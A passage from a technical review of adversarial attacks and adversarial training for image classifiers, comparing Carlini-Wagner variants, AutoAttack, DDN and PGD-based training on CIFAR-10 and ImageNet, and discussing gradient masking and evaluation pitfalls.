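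The designers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. The new attack reduced this to 30%, well below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for adversarial training without the encoding. The network had trained against a weak attack and learned to resist only that one. The designers' own results had already suggested this weakness, because images transferred from another network reduced accuracy further, to 67%, although an attack with full access should do more damage than a transfer.

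| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy in the designers' tests | Accuracy under the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |

PixelDefend uses a generative model to move each image towards a more typical one before classifying it. The input transformations include JPEG compression and rebuilding the image from patches of clean images. Random resizing and padding changes the image's size and position before each classification, so a gradient computed for one random draw may not work for the next. Its designers had called an attack over many draws computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random draws at each step, which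 let them make the classifier give images any label they chose.

Athalye and colleagues still used iterative gradient attacks. For L2 limits, they used the CW formulation and corrected only the gradient it followed. Such an attack, designed with full knowledge of the finished defence, is called an adaptive attack. A standard CW attack is not designed for a particular defence, so a defence that withstands it may only have made the attack's gradients useless.

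Athalye and colleagues list several signs of gradient masking. One-step attacks may outperform iterative ones, or attacks without gradients may outperform those that use them. Random sampling may find errors that gradient descent missed, and a larger radius may not produce more errors. The easiest sign to check with CW is a success rate below 100%.

Two of the nine defences did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and both used adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness of either below what its paper claimed. They left out two other defences because those had proofs of robustness.

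### Three attacks called "C&W"

A result labelled "C&W" can come from the full minimum-norm attack, from PGD with the CW loss, or from a shortened library version. These can give very different scores for the same network.

The full attack returns the distance from each image to the nearest error it found. To turn these distances into a robust accuracy, an experimenter has to choose a radius and count the images whose distance is greater. Without a radius, a complete attack gives every network an accuracy of about 0%, which doesn't measure robustness.

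The attack must also use the same norm as the limit on the perturbation. For example, a classifier might have a linear margin of 0.12 over four pixel values, with slopes of 3, 1, 1 and 1. The smallest L2 perturbation that removes the margin changes the values by 0.03, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, while an L-infinity attack can remove it by changing all four by 0.02. If the L-infinity limit is 0.025, the L2 attack's image exceeds it, so the experimenter counts the original image as robust even though an allowed adversarial example exists.

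PGD with the CW loss replaces cross-entropy with the CW loss and looks for the lowest margin within a fixed radius. It doesn't search for c or minimise distance. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) used this version in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* and labelled it "C&W∞". They followed the code of two earlier papers, so the usage was already established. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) also introduces CW through its loss when describing L-infinity attacks.

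This version of the attack produced a result that seems to show that PGD training leaves networks vulnerable to CW. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD examples at L-infinity radii from 0.03 to 0.15 and tested it at 8/255, or about 0.031. They compared standard adversarial training with their own "friendly" method, which stops PGD soon after the image becomes misclassified. Networks from both methods did badly against "C&W" when the training radius exceeded about 0.075. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the cross-entropy and CW losses lead the search in different directions, so a network trained only on cross-entropy examples is poorly prepared for CW examples.

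Their results for larger networks show the same tendency at smaller radii. The table shows the effect of doubling the training radius from 8/255 to 16/255 while keeping the test radius at about 8/255. TRADES and MART are variants of adversarial training.

| Training method | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under PGD with the CW loss |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly training | 46.1% → 49.9% | 46.8% → 48.7% |
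| Friendly training with TRADES | 56.0% → 57.1% | 54.3% → 54.4% |
| Friendly training with MART | 57.9% → 59.1% | 52.3% → 52.9% |

In each row, the gain against PGD was larger than the gain against the CW loss. Both attacks search the same set of allowed images, so the two figures measure the same kind of robustness. If the CW loss finds more errors, PGD with cross-entropy has missed some, and the lower figure is the better estimate. The results suggest that ordinary PGD overestimates the robustness of networks trained at large radii. They don't show how far such a network's nearest errors lie from the original images, which the full CW attack would measure.

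Results also depend on which library's version of the attack is used. Cinà and colleagues' benchmark included a CIFAR-10 network with a defence that obfuscates gradients by keeping only the strongest signals in each layer. With the same computing limit and no distance limit, Foolbox's CW fooled this network on 99.3% of images, Torchattacks' on 51.4% and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's on 36.9%. An experimenter who had used only the weakest version could have credited the network with 63% accuracy under attack.

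Library defaults also make it easy to mix incompatible results. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) tested a detector with attacks from Torchattacks, including CW. It set a limit of 8/255 for PGD, AutoAttack and three others, but CW has no such setting. The detection rates are therefore for perturbations of different sizes, depending on the attack.

Some attacks called "C&W" have little in common with the original. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025) tests models that answer questions about images, using a "C&W" attack that doesn't involve logits, classes or a search for c. The attack tries to change the image's embedding, the list of numbers that the model computes to represent it. The printed algorithm minimises both the change in the embedding and the change in the image. This would leave the image unchanged, so the code presumably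 reverses one sign.

The attack's four severity levels are also questionable. The number of steps rises from 100 to 400, but the learning rate falls from 0.001 to 0.0001. Adam moves each variable by roughly the learning rate at each step, so the total movement can reach about 0.1 at the mildest level but only 0.04 at the most severe. The most severe level puts more weight on the embedding, but it may still be a weaker attack than the mildest.

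### AutoAttack

AutoAttack, introduced in 2020, avoids many of these problems by fixing the attacks and their settings in advance. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, describe it as the standard benchmark for adversarial robustness. It has four parts:

- **APGD-CE** is PGD with the cross-entropy loss and an automatic step size, which shrinks when progress stalls.
- **APGD with the logit-ratio loss** uses the same search with a different loss.
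- **FAB** is a minimum-norm attack that works like DeepFool but also tries to stay close to the original image.
- **Square** uses no gradients. It changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help.

Accounts of the second and third parts differ. Brooks and colleagues list targeted versions, which try several wrong classes in turn, but *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) lists the second part as an untargeted attack.

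An image counts as robust only if it survives all four parts. Athalye and colleagues had recommended scoring of this kind, because different attacks may break different images. Suppose two attacks each fool a network on 40 of 100 images. If the two sets of images don't overlap, the network's robust accuracy is at most 20%, although testing with either attack alone would give 60%.

The logit-ratio loss, known as DLR, divides the margin by another gap between logits. In its untargeted form, the attack drives down

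margin(x′) / (Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎),

where Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits of x′. Suppose the dog photograph's third-largest logit is 4.1. The CW loss is the margin, 1.7, and the ratio is 1.7/5.0 = 0.34. If defensive distillation multiplies every logit by 100, the CW loss becomes 170 but the ratio stays at 0.34. A defence can't change the ratio just by rescaling its logits.

Rescaling does little harm to the CW loss in most attacks, though. In the full CW attack, a c that is 100 times smaller can compensate for it. L-infinity PGD normally uses only the sign of each gradient, which rescaling doesn't change. Rescaling harms cross-entropy much more, because the gradient can round to zero. The ratio and the CW loss can still move a search in different directions, since the ratio also depends on the third-largest logit.

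Cinà and colleagues benchmarked two versions of APGD on ImageNet. The version that used cross-entropy loss scored 36.2% for the L2 norm and 39.1% for L-infinity, while the version that used the logit ratio scored 95.9% and 97.0%. The loss may not account for the whole gap, because the two programs may differ in other ways.

Practical advantages help explain why AutoAttack replaced CW as the common test. It reports accuracy at a stated radius, which a leaderboard can use directly, while CW reports distances. It also works well in the L-infinity norm, which most adversarial training uses and where CW is weak. In Cinà and colleagues' benchmark, CW was among the five worst L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10. Its weaker version scored 62.5% and took 2,314 seconds, compared with 97.6% and 626 seconds for targeted APGD. AutoAttack also combines several attacks, including APGD and FAB, so it doesn't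 depend on a single method. On the network with obfuscated gradients, FAB scored below 1% for L-infinity while APGD scored above 93%.

But AutoAttack is a fixed test that isn't adapted to the defence being tested. It can miss errors, as it did on the RobustBench entry that lost first place after another attack found them. A new defence, especially one that is random or has no usable gradient, should still be tested with an adaptive attack.

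### Where CW ranks and how researchers use it

No version of CW ranked among Cinà and colleagues' top five attacks for any norm, on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. For the L2 norm on CIFAR-10, the gap between CW and the top-ranked attack depended heavily on the network. The table gives scores for three defended networks.

| Defence | Best CW version | Weakest CW version | Leading attack |
|---|---|---|---|
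| Certified defence | 60.3% (Torchattacks) | 44.0% (CleverHans) | 88.7% (DDN) |
| Adversarial training meant to cover unseen attacks | 95.2% (CleverHans) | 44.8% (Torchattacks) | 98.0% (DDN) |
| Obfuscated gradients | 79.0% (AdvLib) | 58.0% (Adversarial Robustness Toolbox) | 95.8% (APGD) |

DDN is a faster L2 attack that adjusts the direction and length of the perturbation separately. No CW implementation was consistently the best. The CleverHans version was the weakest of the five on the first network but came within three points of the leader on the second. CW also did poorly on the certified network, so a comparison using only CW could overstate such a network's robustness in cases its proof doesn't cover.

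Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all the leading attacks normalise or project the gradient, so the size of a step doesn't depend on the size of the gradient. The top-ranked attacks also change their step size as they go, and few use Adam. CW has to split the benchmark's limited number of steps among several values of c, so the ranking measures efficiency as well as strength.

Researchers still use CW as an additional test. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention* runs the L2 version separately from AutoAttack. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes CW as stronger than the fast gradient sign method but says it requires more computation. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) uses the L2 attack and a fast gradient attack to test a network that helps assess the quality of CT scans.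 The paper calls CW a widely adopted benchmark, nearly ten years after Carlini and Wagner proposed that use.

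## Training a network on Carlini and Wagner examples

Both defences that Athalye and colleagues could not weaken used adversarial training. CW seems a natural source of training images because it looks for the smallest change that makes a network misclassify an image. A developer could retrain a network on a stored set of CW images, run the full attack throughout training, replace it with a faster minimum-norm attack, or use the CW loss in PGD.

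### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that minimise a loss ℓ, usually cross-entropy, averaged over the training images. Adversarial training minimises the worst loss that an attacker could cause within a radius ε:

minimise over θ the average, over all training images x with correct class t, of max ℓ(θ, x + δ, t), taken over every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, credit this formulation to Madry and colleagues, who published it in 2018. Finding the exact maximum is NP-hard, so Madry and colleagues approximated it with PGD. For an L-infinity radius, each update of the weights goes as follows:

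1. Start from a random δ within the radius.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to δ and move every pixel value by a step α in the direction that raises the loss: δ ← δ + α · sign(∇ℓ).
3. Cut any change larger than ε back to ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until K steps are complete.
5. Treat δ as fixed and change the weights to lower the loss on x + δ.

On CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues used ten attack steps of size 2/255 with a radius of 8/255. Each update then takes eleven gradient computations instead of one. The attack runs again on the new weights after each update, so the network never trains on images made for earlier weights.

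### Why a minimum-norm attack is an awkward fit

CW stops at the decision boundary, whereas the min-max objective requires the worst point within a radius. In the linear model from earlier, the margin at distance d is 1 − 5d, so CW returns an image at distance 0.2, where the two classes tie and the cross-entropy is 0.69. If the radius is 0.5, the worst allowed image is at distance 0.5 and has a cross-entropy of 1.70, so the CW image is much too weak. If the radius is 0.1, the CW image is outside the allowed region, and the worst image inside it has a cross-entropy of only 0.47.

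*Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) notes that a higher confidence setting κ moves CW images further past the boundary. This doesn't solve the problem, because κ sets a lead in logits, and the distance needed to gain that lead varies from image to image. In the linear model, κ = 1.5 puts the image at a distance of exactly 0.5. If the margin fell twice as fast, reaching that distance would take κ = 4.

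Training on the closest adversarial example suits a different objective, which is to push the boundary as far as possible from each training image. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) proved that lowering the loss at this example increases the image's distance from the boundary, provided the update is small enough. In the linear model, if an update raises the margin from 0 to 0.1 at distance 0.2 and leaves the slope unchanged, the boundary moves from 0.2 to 0.22.

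Training at a fixed radius is not guaranteed to increase an example's distance to the decision boundary when the radius is larger than that distance. Suppose the margin at distance d from the example is 1 − 5d, and an update changes it to 0.9 − 4.6d. At a training radius of 0.5, the margin improves from −1.5 to −1.4, which is the training objective, but the boundary moves closer, from 0.2 to 0.196. Ding and colleagues show that fixed-radius training raises a lower bound on the distance to the boundary when the radius is smaller than that distance, but only an upper bound when the radius is larger.

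Ding and colleagues looked for this effect in two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained with PGD at an L2 radius of 2.5 and one with their own method, MMA, which trains at the boundary. Of 500 training images, 37.8% were less than 0.05 from an error in the PGD network, compared with 20.4% in the MMA network. They conclude that PGD training "gives up" on difficult images. But much of the gap may be ordinary error. With the same settings, PGD networks misclassified about 35% of unaltered test images and MMA networks about 18%, and an image that is already misclassified has a distance of zero, so it counts as less than 0.05 from an error. A radius of 2.5 is also five times the one commonly used in L2 tests on CIFAR-10.

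Friendly adversarial training, introduced by Zhang and colleagues, stops PGD a set number of steps after the network's first error. When they increased this number on two CIFAR-10 networks, robust accuracy rose for about the first two steps and then levelled off, while clean accuracy kept falling. A larger network trained this way had 89.3% clean accuracy and 46.1% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for standard adversarial training. It therefore seems that training images must lie somewhat past the decision boundary but don't have to be the worst in the allowed region.

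### Retraining on stored images

The way to train with CW that takes the least computation is to attack an ordinary network once, add the resulting images to the training set with their correct labels, and train again. Thakur, Ding and Li (2020), in *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested this on CIFAR-10 and on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels. They used the L2 attack and targeted the least likely class. For CIFAR-10, they made an adversarial version of each of the 50,000 training images, plus 10,000 adversarial test images.

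| Dataset | Fooled before retraining | Accuracy on stored adversarial test images after retraining | Fooled by a fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 90.8% | 99% |
| TinyImageNet | 99% | about 70% | 99% |

The retrained networks classified the stored images almost as well as unaltered ones, but new CW images fooled them as often as before. Thakur and colleagues explain that the new attack follows the gradients of the retrained network. The stored images target weak points that the network had before retraining.

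The high accuracy on stored images is weak evidence that training made the networks more robust. CW images made with a low κ often fail to transfer to other networks, so a second network trained only on ordinary images might also have classified many of them correctly. Thakur and colleagues did not report how such a network performed.

The 99% fooling rate is hard to interpret too, because the attack had no distance limit and Thakur and colleagues did not report how large the perturbations were before and after retraining. The fooling rate could still have been 99% even if the mean perturbation size had risen tenfold. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.37% both before and after retraining, which is an indirect sign that robustness changed little, since training that makes a network robust usually lowers clean accuracy.

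Ding and colleagues measured CW distances on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The mean L2 distance was 0.09 for an ordinary network with a clean accuracy of 95.1%. It was 0.80 for a network trained with PGD at an L2 radius of 0.5, which had a clean accuracy of 89.2%, and 1.01 for one trained at a radius of 1, which had a clean accuracy of 83.8%. Training on fresh PGD images at every update thus made the mean distance to the errors that CW finds about ten times as large, although neither PGD-trained network had trained on CW images.

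Thakur and colleagues also retrained on images from the fast gradient sign method. A new attack with the same method then fooled the CIFAR-10 network on about 45% of images, down from 93%. This rate is easier to interpret because the perturbation size is fixed, but it does not measure resistance to stronger attacks at that size. Thakur and colleagues conclude that retraining defends networks well in practice because attackers rarely have continuing access to a network's gradients. However, Carlini and Wagner point out that attackers can train a substitute network, which counts against this conclusion.

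### Running the full attack throughout training

Generating new CW images at every update would avoid the problem with stored ones, but it would take too long on ImageNet. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) reports the running time of the untargeted L2 CW attack, with the full search over c, on 1,000 ImageNet images. The attack took 127,756 seconds, or about 35 hours, against an undefended Inception v3 on one GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics processor released in 2017.

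At 128 seconds per image, one pass over ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would take a single processor about 164 million seconds, or about 5.2 years. Thirty passes would take about 156 years of processor time, not counting the weight updates.

Even this estimate depends on the attack often stopping early. Rony and colleagues' version stopped optimizing with a value of c when progress stalled, and it used an average of 21,309 gradient computations per image out of a possible 90,000. If every image needed all 90,000, one pass would take about 22 years.

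Hardware is much faster now than in 2018, so the ratio between the attacks' running times matters more than the running times in years. Both CW and DDN, the faster attack that Rony and colleagues proposed, took about six seconds per gradient step for 1,000 images, so the difference in total time comes almost entirely from the number of steps. The table extrapolates their measurements to one pass over ImageNet and adds an estimate for ten-step PGD at the same speed.

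| Attack | Gradients per image | Time for 1,000 images | Time for one pass | Mean L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW, full search | 21,309 | 127,756 s | 5.2 years | 0.469 |
| CW, fixed c, at most 100 steps | 48 | 287 s | 4.3 days | 0.986 |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 5,934 s | 88 days | 0.362 |
| DDN, 100 steps | 100 | 594 s | 8.8 days | 0.383 |
| PGD, 10 steps (estimate) | 10 | about 60 s | about 21 hours | – |

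Even on a processor 50 times faster, a pass with the full CW attack would take more than five weeks, compared with about four hours for 100-step DDN and less than half an hour for ten-step PGD. Using a fixed c instead of searching for one makes CW fast enough for training, but the perturbations are then about twice as large. The resulting images no longer show where the nearest decision boundary is, which was the reason for using CW.

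The full attack is closer to practical on CIFAR-10. Rony and colleagues timed it at 1,793 seconds per 1,000 images on a small network, which implies about 25 hours for one pass over the 50,000 training images and about a month for thirty passes. They nevertheless call the attack impractical for training.

### A faster minimum-norm attack

DDN stands for "decoupled direction and norm". It does without CW's weight c, whose best value Rony and colleagues found to range from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ across MNIST images, a factor of about 65,000. Instead, it uses the gradient only to choose the perturbation's direction and sets the length by a simple rule:

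1. Start at the original image with a length ε of 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy, scale it to a fixed step size, and add it to the perturbation.
3. If the current image is misclassified, shrink ε by 5%. Otherwise, increase ε by 5%.
4. Rescale the perturbation to length ε and clip the pixel values to the valid range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and return the closest misclassified image found.

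The step size falls gradually from 1 to 0.01. The 5% figure is based on the number of steps, since 100 reductions of 5% shrink the perturbation's length from 1 to about 0.006. That is roughly one and a half brightness levels on a single pixel value, so DDN can reach almost the smallest change that an image file can store.

On the linear model, where the nearest error is at 0.2, the length grows to 1.05 and then shrinks until it falls below 0.2 at step 34. It then moves back and forth across the boundary. One increase and one reduction multiply the length by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so each return to the misclassified side is slightly closer to the boundary. By step 45 the attack has found an error at 0.2004 without having to search for c.

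In the untargeted test on ImageNet, 100-step DDN found perturbations that were 18% shorter on average than those from the full CW attack, using about 1/213 as many gradient evaluations. It failed on 0.4% of images. The comparison may overstate DDN's advantage, because Carlini and Wagner reported a mean perturbation length of 0.32 for the easiest targets on the same type of network. In the average case for targeted attacks, the mean length was 1.03 for 100-step DDN and 0.84 for 1,000-step DDN, compared with Carlini and Wagner's published figure of 0.96 for random targets.

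Rony and colleagues then used DDN to train a Wide ResNet, an image network, on CIFAR-10. They trained it for 200 passes on ordinary images, then for 30 passes on images perturbed by 100-step DDN, capping each perturbation at an L2 length of 1. The cap keeps training images within a fixed radius of the originals, but when the decision boundary is closer than that, DDN still produces an example near the boundary instead of the worst point within the radius.

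At an L2 radius of 0.5, the network trained on DDN examples kept 67.6% accuracy, compared with 56.1% for a public network from Madry and colleagues. At a radius of 1, the figures were 39.9% and 24.4%. Both networks were attacked with CW, DeepFool and DDN, and the accuracies are based on the smallest perturbation any of the three found for each image.

This comparison isn't fair to PGD training. Ding and colleagues list the Madry group's public CIFAR-10 network among those trained against L-infinity attacks, but Rony and colleagues tested it with L2 attacks. The 11.5-point gap therefore combines the effect of the norm with the effect of the attack.

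Networks trained with PGD in the L2 norm are a better baseline. Ding and colleagues tested several of them with repeated PGD attacks and with adversarial images made to attack other networks.

| Training | Clean accuracy | L2 radius 0.5 | L2 radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDN, L2 length up to 1 | 89.0% | 67.6% | 39.9% |
| Madry network, L-infinity PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 24.4% |
| PGD, L2 radius 0.5 | 89.1% | 65.6% | 33.2% |
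| PGD, L2 radius 1 | 83.3% | 66.7% | 46.1% |

The first two rows come from Rony and colleagues and the last two from Ding and colleagues, so the attacks differ and the networks may too. At a radius of 0.5, DDN's lead shrinks to one or two points. At a radius of 1, DDN is ahead of one PGD network and behind the other. Gowal and colleagues also list an earlier L2-trained ResNet-50 with an accuracy of 90.8% on clean images and 69.2% under AutoAttack at a radius of 128/255, or about 0.5. Both figures are higher than the DDN network's.

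On MNIST, Ding and colleagues put the public DDN network through the same tests as their own PGD networks. At an L2 radius of 2, the DDN network kept 77.7% accuracy, compared with 72.7% for a network trained with PGD at that radius. At a radius of 3, it kept only 25.4%, compared with 38.9% for a network trained with PGD at radius 3. Clean accuracy was 99.0% for the DDN network, 98.8% for the radius-2 PGD network and 97.1% for the radius-3 PGD network. Training near the boundary seems to have helped at moderate radii here, while PGD training at a larger radius improved robustness at larger radii but lowered clean accuracy.

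Ding and colleagues regard DDN training as a form of their method, MMA. MMA finds the boundary by running PGD and then searching along the line from the original image to the PGD result. In the L-infinity norm on CIFAR-10, an MMA network kept 47.2% accuracy at a radius of 8/255, and a PGD network trained at that radius kept 46.5%. At 16/255, the figures were 18.9% and 12.3%. TRADES, another variant of adversarial training, did better than MMA at 8/255, with 52.9%, but slightly worse at 16/255.

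Training only on boundary images made the loss very flat around each image, so PGD had trouble finding the boundary during training. One such network kept 53.7% accuracy at 8/255 under direct PGD attacks but 46.3% once attack images transferred from other networks were included, a gap of 7.4 points. Adding the loss on unaltered images to the objective made the loss surface steeper and reduced the gap to 3.0 points.

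Ding and colleagues think gradient masking is unlikely because a gradient-free attack found no errors that PGD had missed. But they ran that check on only 100 test images, with networks trained on the combined loss. Direct attacks should do at least as well as transferred ones, so the 7.4-point gap suggests that the flat surface made PGD less effective.

DDN, a minimum-norm attack, has also been used to train networks on ImageNet, though with only two steps. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) compared it with one step of PGD in training ResNet-50 networks for randomised smoothing, which classifies an image by majority vote over noisy copies and can certify the result. The best certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.5 was 56% with DDN and 54% with PGD. PGD was better at larger radii, with 43% against 42% at a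 radius of 1 and 37% against 34% at 1.5. The test used 500 images, so a difference of two points is ten images.

Two steps are also too few for DDN to act as a minimum-norm attack. With Rony and colleagues' settings, the perturbation's length for a correctly classified image goes from 1 to 1.05 and then to either 0.9975 or 1.1025, however far away the decision boundary is. The experiment shows that DDN's update rule works at ImageNet scale, but we can learn little from it about training on the closest errors.

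Newer attacks could replace DDN. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, 2021) describes one that also adjusts the perturbation's length as it runs, but works in the L-infinity norm too, the norm most adversarial training uses. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) lists another, SuperDeepFool, which takes little computation, like DeepFool, but finds much smaller perturbations.

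### PGD with the CW loss

The remaining option is to search for training images using PGD with the CW loss. This fits the min-max objective and takes no more compute than ordinary PGD training. Gowal and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10 with a Wide ResNet, ten PGD steps and an L-infinity radius of 8/255, but still used cross-entropy to update the weights.

They tested each network with two attacks. The weaker one was 40-step PGD with the CW loss. The stronger one combined PGD on cross-entropy, PGD on the logit ratio from AutoAttack, and a search that targets the wrong classes separately, all with more steps and several restarts. Some networks also trained on 500,000 extra images.

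| Loss in the search for training images | Clean accuracy | Weaker attack | Stronger attack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 84.85% | 53.87% | 50.80% | 3.07 |
| CW loss | 85.12% | 54.72% | 48.79% | 5.93 |
| Cross-entropy, extra images | 90.93% | 61.46% | 58.41% | 3.05 |
| CW loss, extra images | 90.01% | 61.53% | 55.18% | 6.35 |

The network trained with the CW loss was more robust against the weaker attack in both settings, but against the stronger attack the network trained with cross-entropy scored 2.0 points higher, or 3.2 with extra images. Ten repeats of the cross-entropy baseline varied by only about 0.2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

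Gowal and colleagues attribute the larger drop to gradient masking. Training lowers the loss on the images the attack finds, which can either make the network robust or distort the loss surface so that the attack stops before it reaches images the network misclassifies. The weaker test used the same loss as the training attack, so it was likely to miss the same errors.

They don't explain why the CW loss encourages masking more than cross-entropy does, but Ding and colleagues suggest a reason. The CW loss depends on only two logits, those of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class. Suppose a photograph of a dog has logits of 7.4 for "wolf" and 7.3 for "fox". The gradient of the CW loss doesn't depend on the "fox" logit until a small step raises it above "wolf", and then it depends on "fox" instead of "wolf". Ding and colleagues found gradients of this loss unstable in training.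 A network could exploit such switches by making the leading wrong class hard to reach while leaving another one close. A search that targets wrong classes separately would find the closer one, which fits the larger drop under Gowal and colleagues' stronger attack.

Cross-entropy avoids sudden switches because it takes every class into account. If the other logits are much lower, its gradient gives "wolf" about 52% of the weight among the wrong classes and "fox" about 48%, and the shares change smoothly. Ding and colleagues make the connection exact with a softened version of the CW loss:

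ln( Σ exp Z(x)ₖ ) − Z(x)ₜ, with the sum taken over all classes k other than t.

A smooth form of the CW loss has a gradient that always points in the same direction as the gradient of cross-entropy. L-infinity PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so ordinary PGD training with cross-entropy produces the same training images as training with this smooth loss.

Changing the rest of the training objective reduced the masking. With TRADES, which penalises differences between the network's outputs on the original and perturbed images, and no extra images, the drop for the CW loss was 3.2 points. Cross-entropy still did better under the stronger attack, with 52.8% compared with 51.3% for the CW loss.

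A margin-like term in the weight update may cause a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues describe such a term in MART, another variant of adversarial training, and compare it to CW. The term widens the gap between the correct class's probability and the largest other one. Gowal and colleagues found that MART tends to produce moderate gradient masking. In an extreme case, a large MART network kept 71.1% accuracy under 20-step PGD but only 60.6% under their stronger attack. MART also changes other parts of the loss, so these results don't isolate the effect of the margin term.

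The choice of loss could matter more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. The softened loss exceeds the CW loss by at most the logarithm of the number of wrong classes, which is 2.2 for CIFAR-10 and 6.9 for ImageNet. The leading wrong class also has more chances to change on ImageNet, because many of its classes are closely related, such as dog breeds. A brief literature search found no experiment that tests this, no ImageNet network trained with either the full CW attack or PGD on the CW loss, and no work from 2025 or 2026 on training with CW examples.

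## Adversarial training on ImageNet

The most robust ImageNet networks were trained on PGD examples made in only two or three steps. Researchers took several years to achieve this robustness because the first attempts produced networks that appeared robust but were not.

### Early failures

Early attempts used a single attack step to save computation. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) examined an Inception v3 model trained this way, with changes of up to 16/256 to each pixel value. The table gives the model's error rates on 10,000 test images.

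| Attack | Undefended network | Network trained on single-step examples |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| A random step, then a gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

On the trained network, a random first step helped the attacker more than a gradient step did. Tramèr and colleagues explain that training can lower the loss on single-step examples either by making the network robust or by making its loss surface curve so sharply around each image that the gradient points in a useless direction. The second outcome, a form of gradient masking, occurred here.

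Ensemble adversarial training adds adversarial images made on other, fixed networks, whose gradients the training can't distort. For Inception v3, it reduced the highest error rate under any of 20 transferred attacks from 40.8% to 33.4%. An attacker with full access to the network could still defeat it with a multi-step attack. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) reports that all earlier ImageNet defences had error rates of 99% under strong attacks of this kind.

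### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan and colleagues were the first to run PGD training on ImageNet, which took 53 GPUs about six days. They trained on a mixture of unaltered and attacked images. Every attack was targeted, meaning it aimed to make the network predict a particular wrong class. The network kept only 3.9% accuracy under attacks with up to ten steps and a radius of up to 16/255.

They then added a penalty for any difference between an image's logits before and after the attack:

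loss = (usual loss on both images) + λ · ‖Z(x) − Z(x′)‖²,

where x′ is the attacked image and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The idea was to teach the network that the two images are versions of the same picture, as well as members of the same class. Accuracy under attack rose to 27.9%, and clean accuracy was 72%.

Within months, *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) showed that ordinary PGD with more steps reduced the released network's accuracy to 0.6%. Raising the number of steps from 20 to 100 in the inventors' test code already lowered accuracy substantially, and the final attack ran for up to 1,000. It produced the attacker's chosen class on 98.6% of images. The loss surface around some images was bumpier than in an undefended network, so the attack took longer to converge.

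The method's developers accepted this result but replied that the 27.9% came from different networks, which they had not released. The result therefore doesn't directly refute that figure. But the figure is weak evidence for the method, because it was based on at most ten attack steps and the released networks failed under longer attacks.

The radius of 16/255 also made the task much harder than today's standard test at 4/255, so the 3.9% for plain PGD training is weak evidence of how the method performs at smaller radii.

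### Reusing gradients

PGD training with K steps needs K + 1 gradient computations per update. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, describe a network that another group had trained with 30-step PGD, at 31 times the usual cost, on 128 processors. Their own method removes the extra computations by using each one twice:

1. Add the current perturbation δ to a batch of images and compute the loss.
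2. Run one backward pass, which gives the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the pixels together.
3. Update the weights with the first gradient.
4. Move every pixel's δ by ε in the direction that raises the loss, and cut it back to the radius.
5. Repeat these steps m times on the same batch, then carry δ over to the next batch.

The method divides the number of passes over the dataset by m to keep the total computation equal to that of ordinary training. The choice of m matters, as these results for a ResNet-50 at L-infinity radius 2/255 show.

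| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 100-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.0% | 0.04% |
| Free, m = 2 | 71.2% | 36.3% |
| Free, m = 4 | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Free, m = 6 | 60.6% | 41.9% |
| Free, m = 8 | 58.1% | 40.0% |

Each run took less than 50 hours on four processors of the type Kannan and colleagues used. That is about 8 processor-days, compared with their 318, although the networks and attacks differ.

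Free training is faster but gives up some robustness. At radius 4/255, a free-trained ResNet-50 had 60.2% clean accuracy and 31.8% accuracy under PGD attack. Two-step PGD training of the same network reached 64.1% and 36.3% but took three and a half times as long. Free training of the larger ResNet-152 roughly matched those results, with 64.4% and 36.0%. It took about 2.4 times as long as free training of the ResNet-50, so it was faster than two-step PGD training of the smaller network.

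### A single step from a random start

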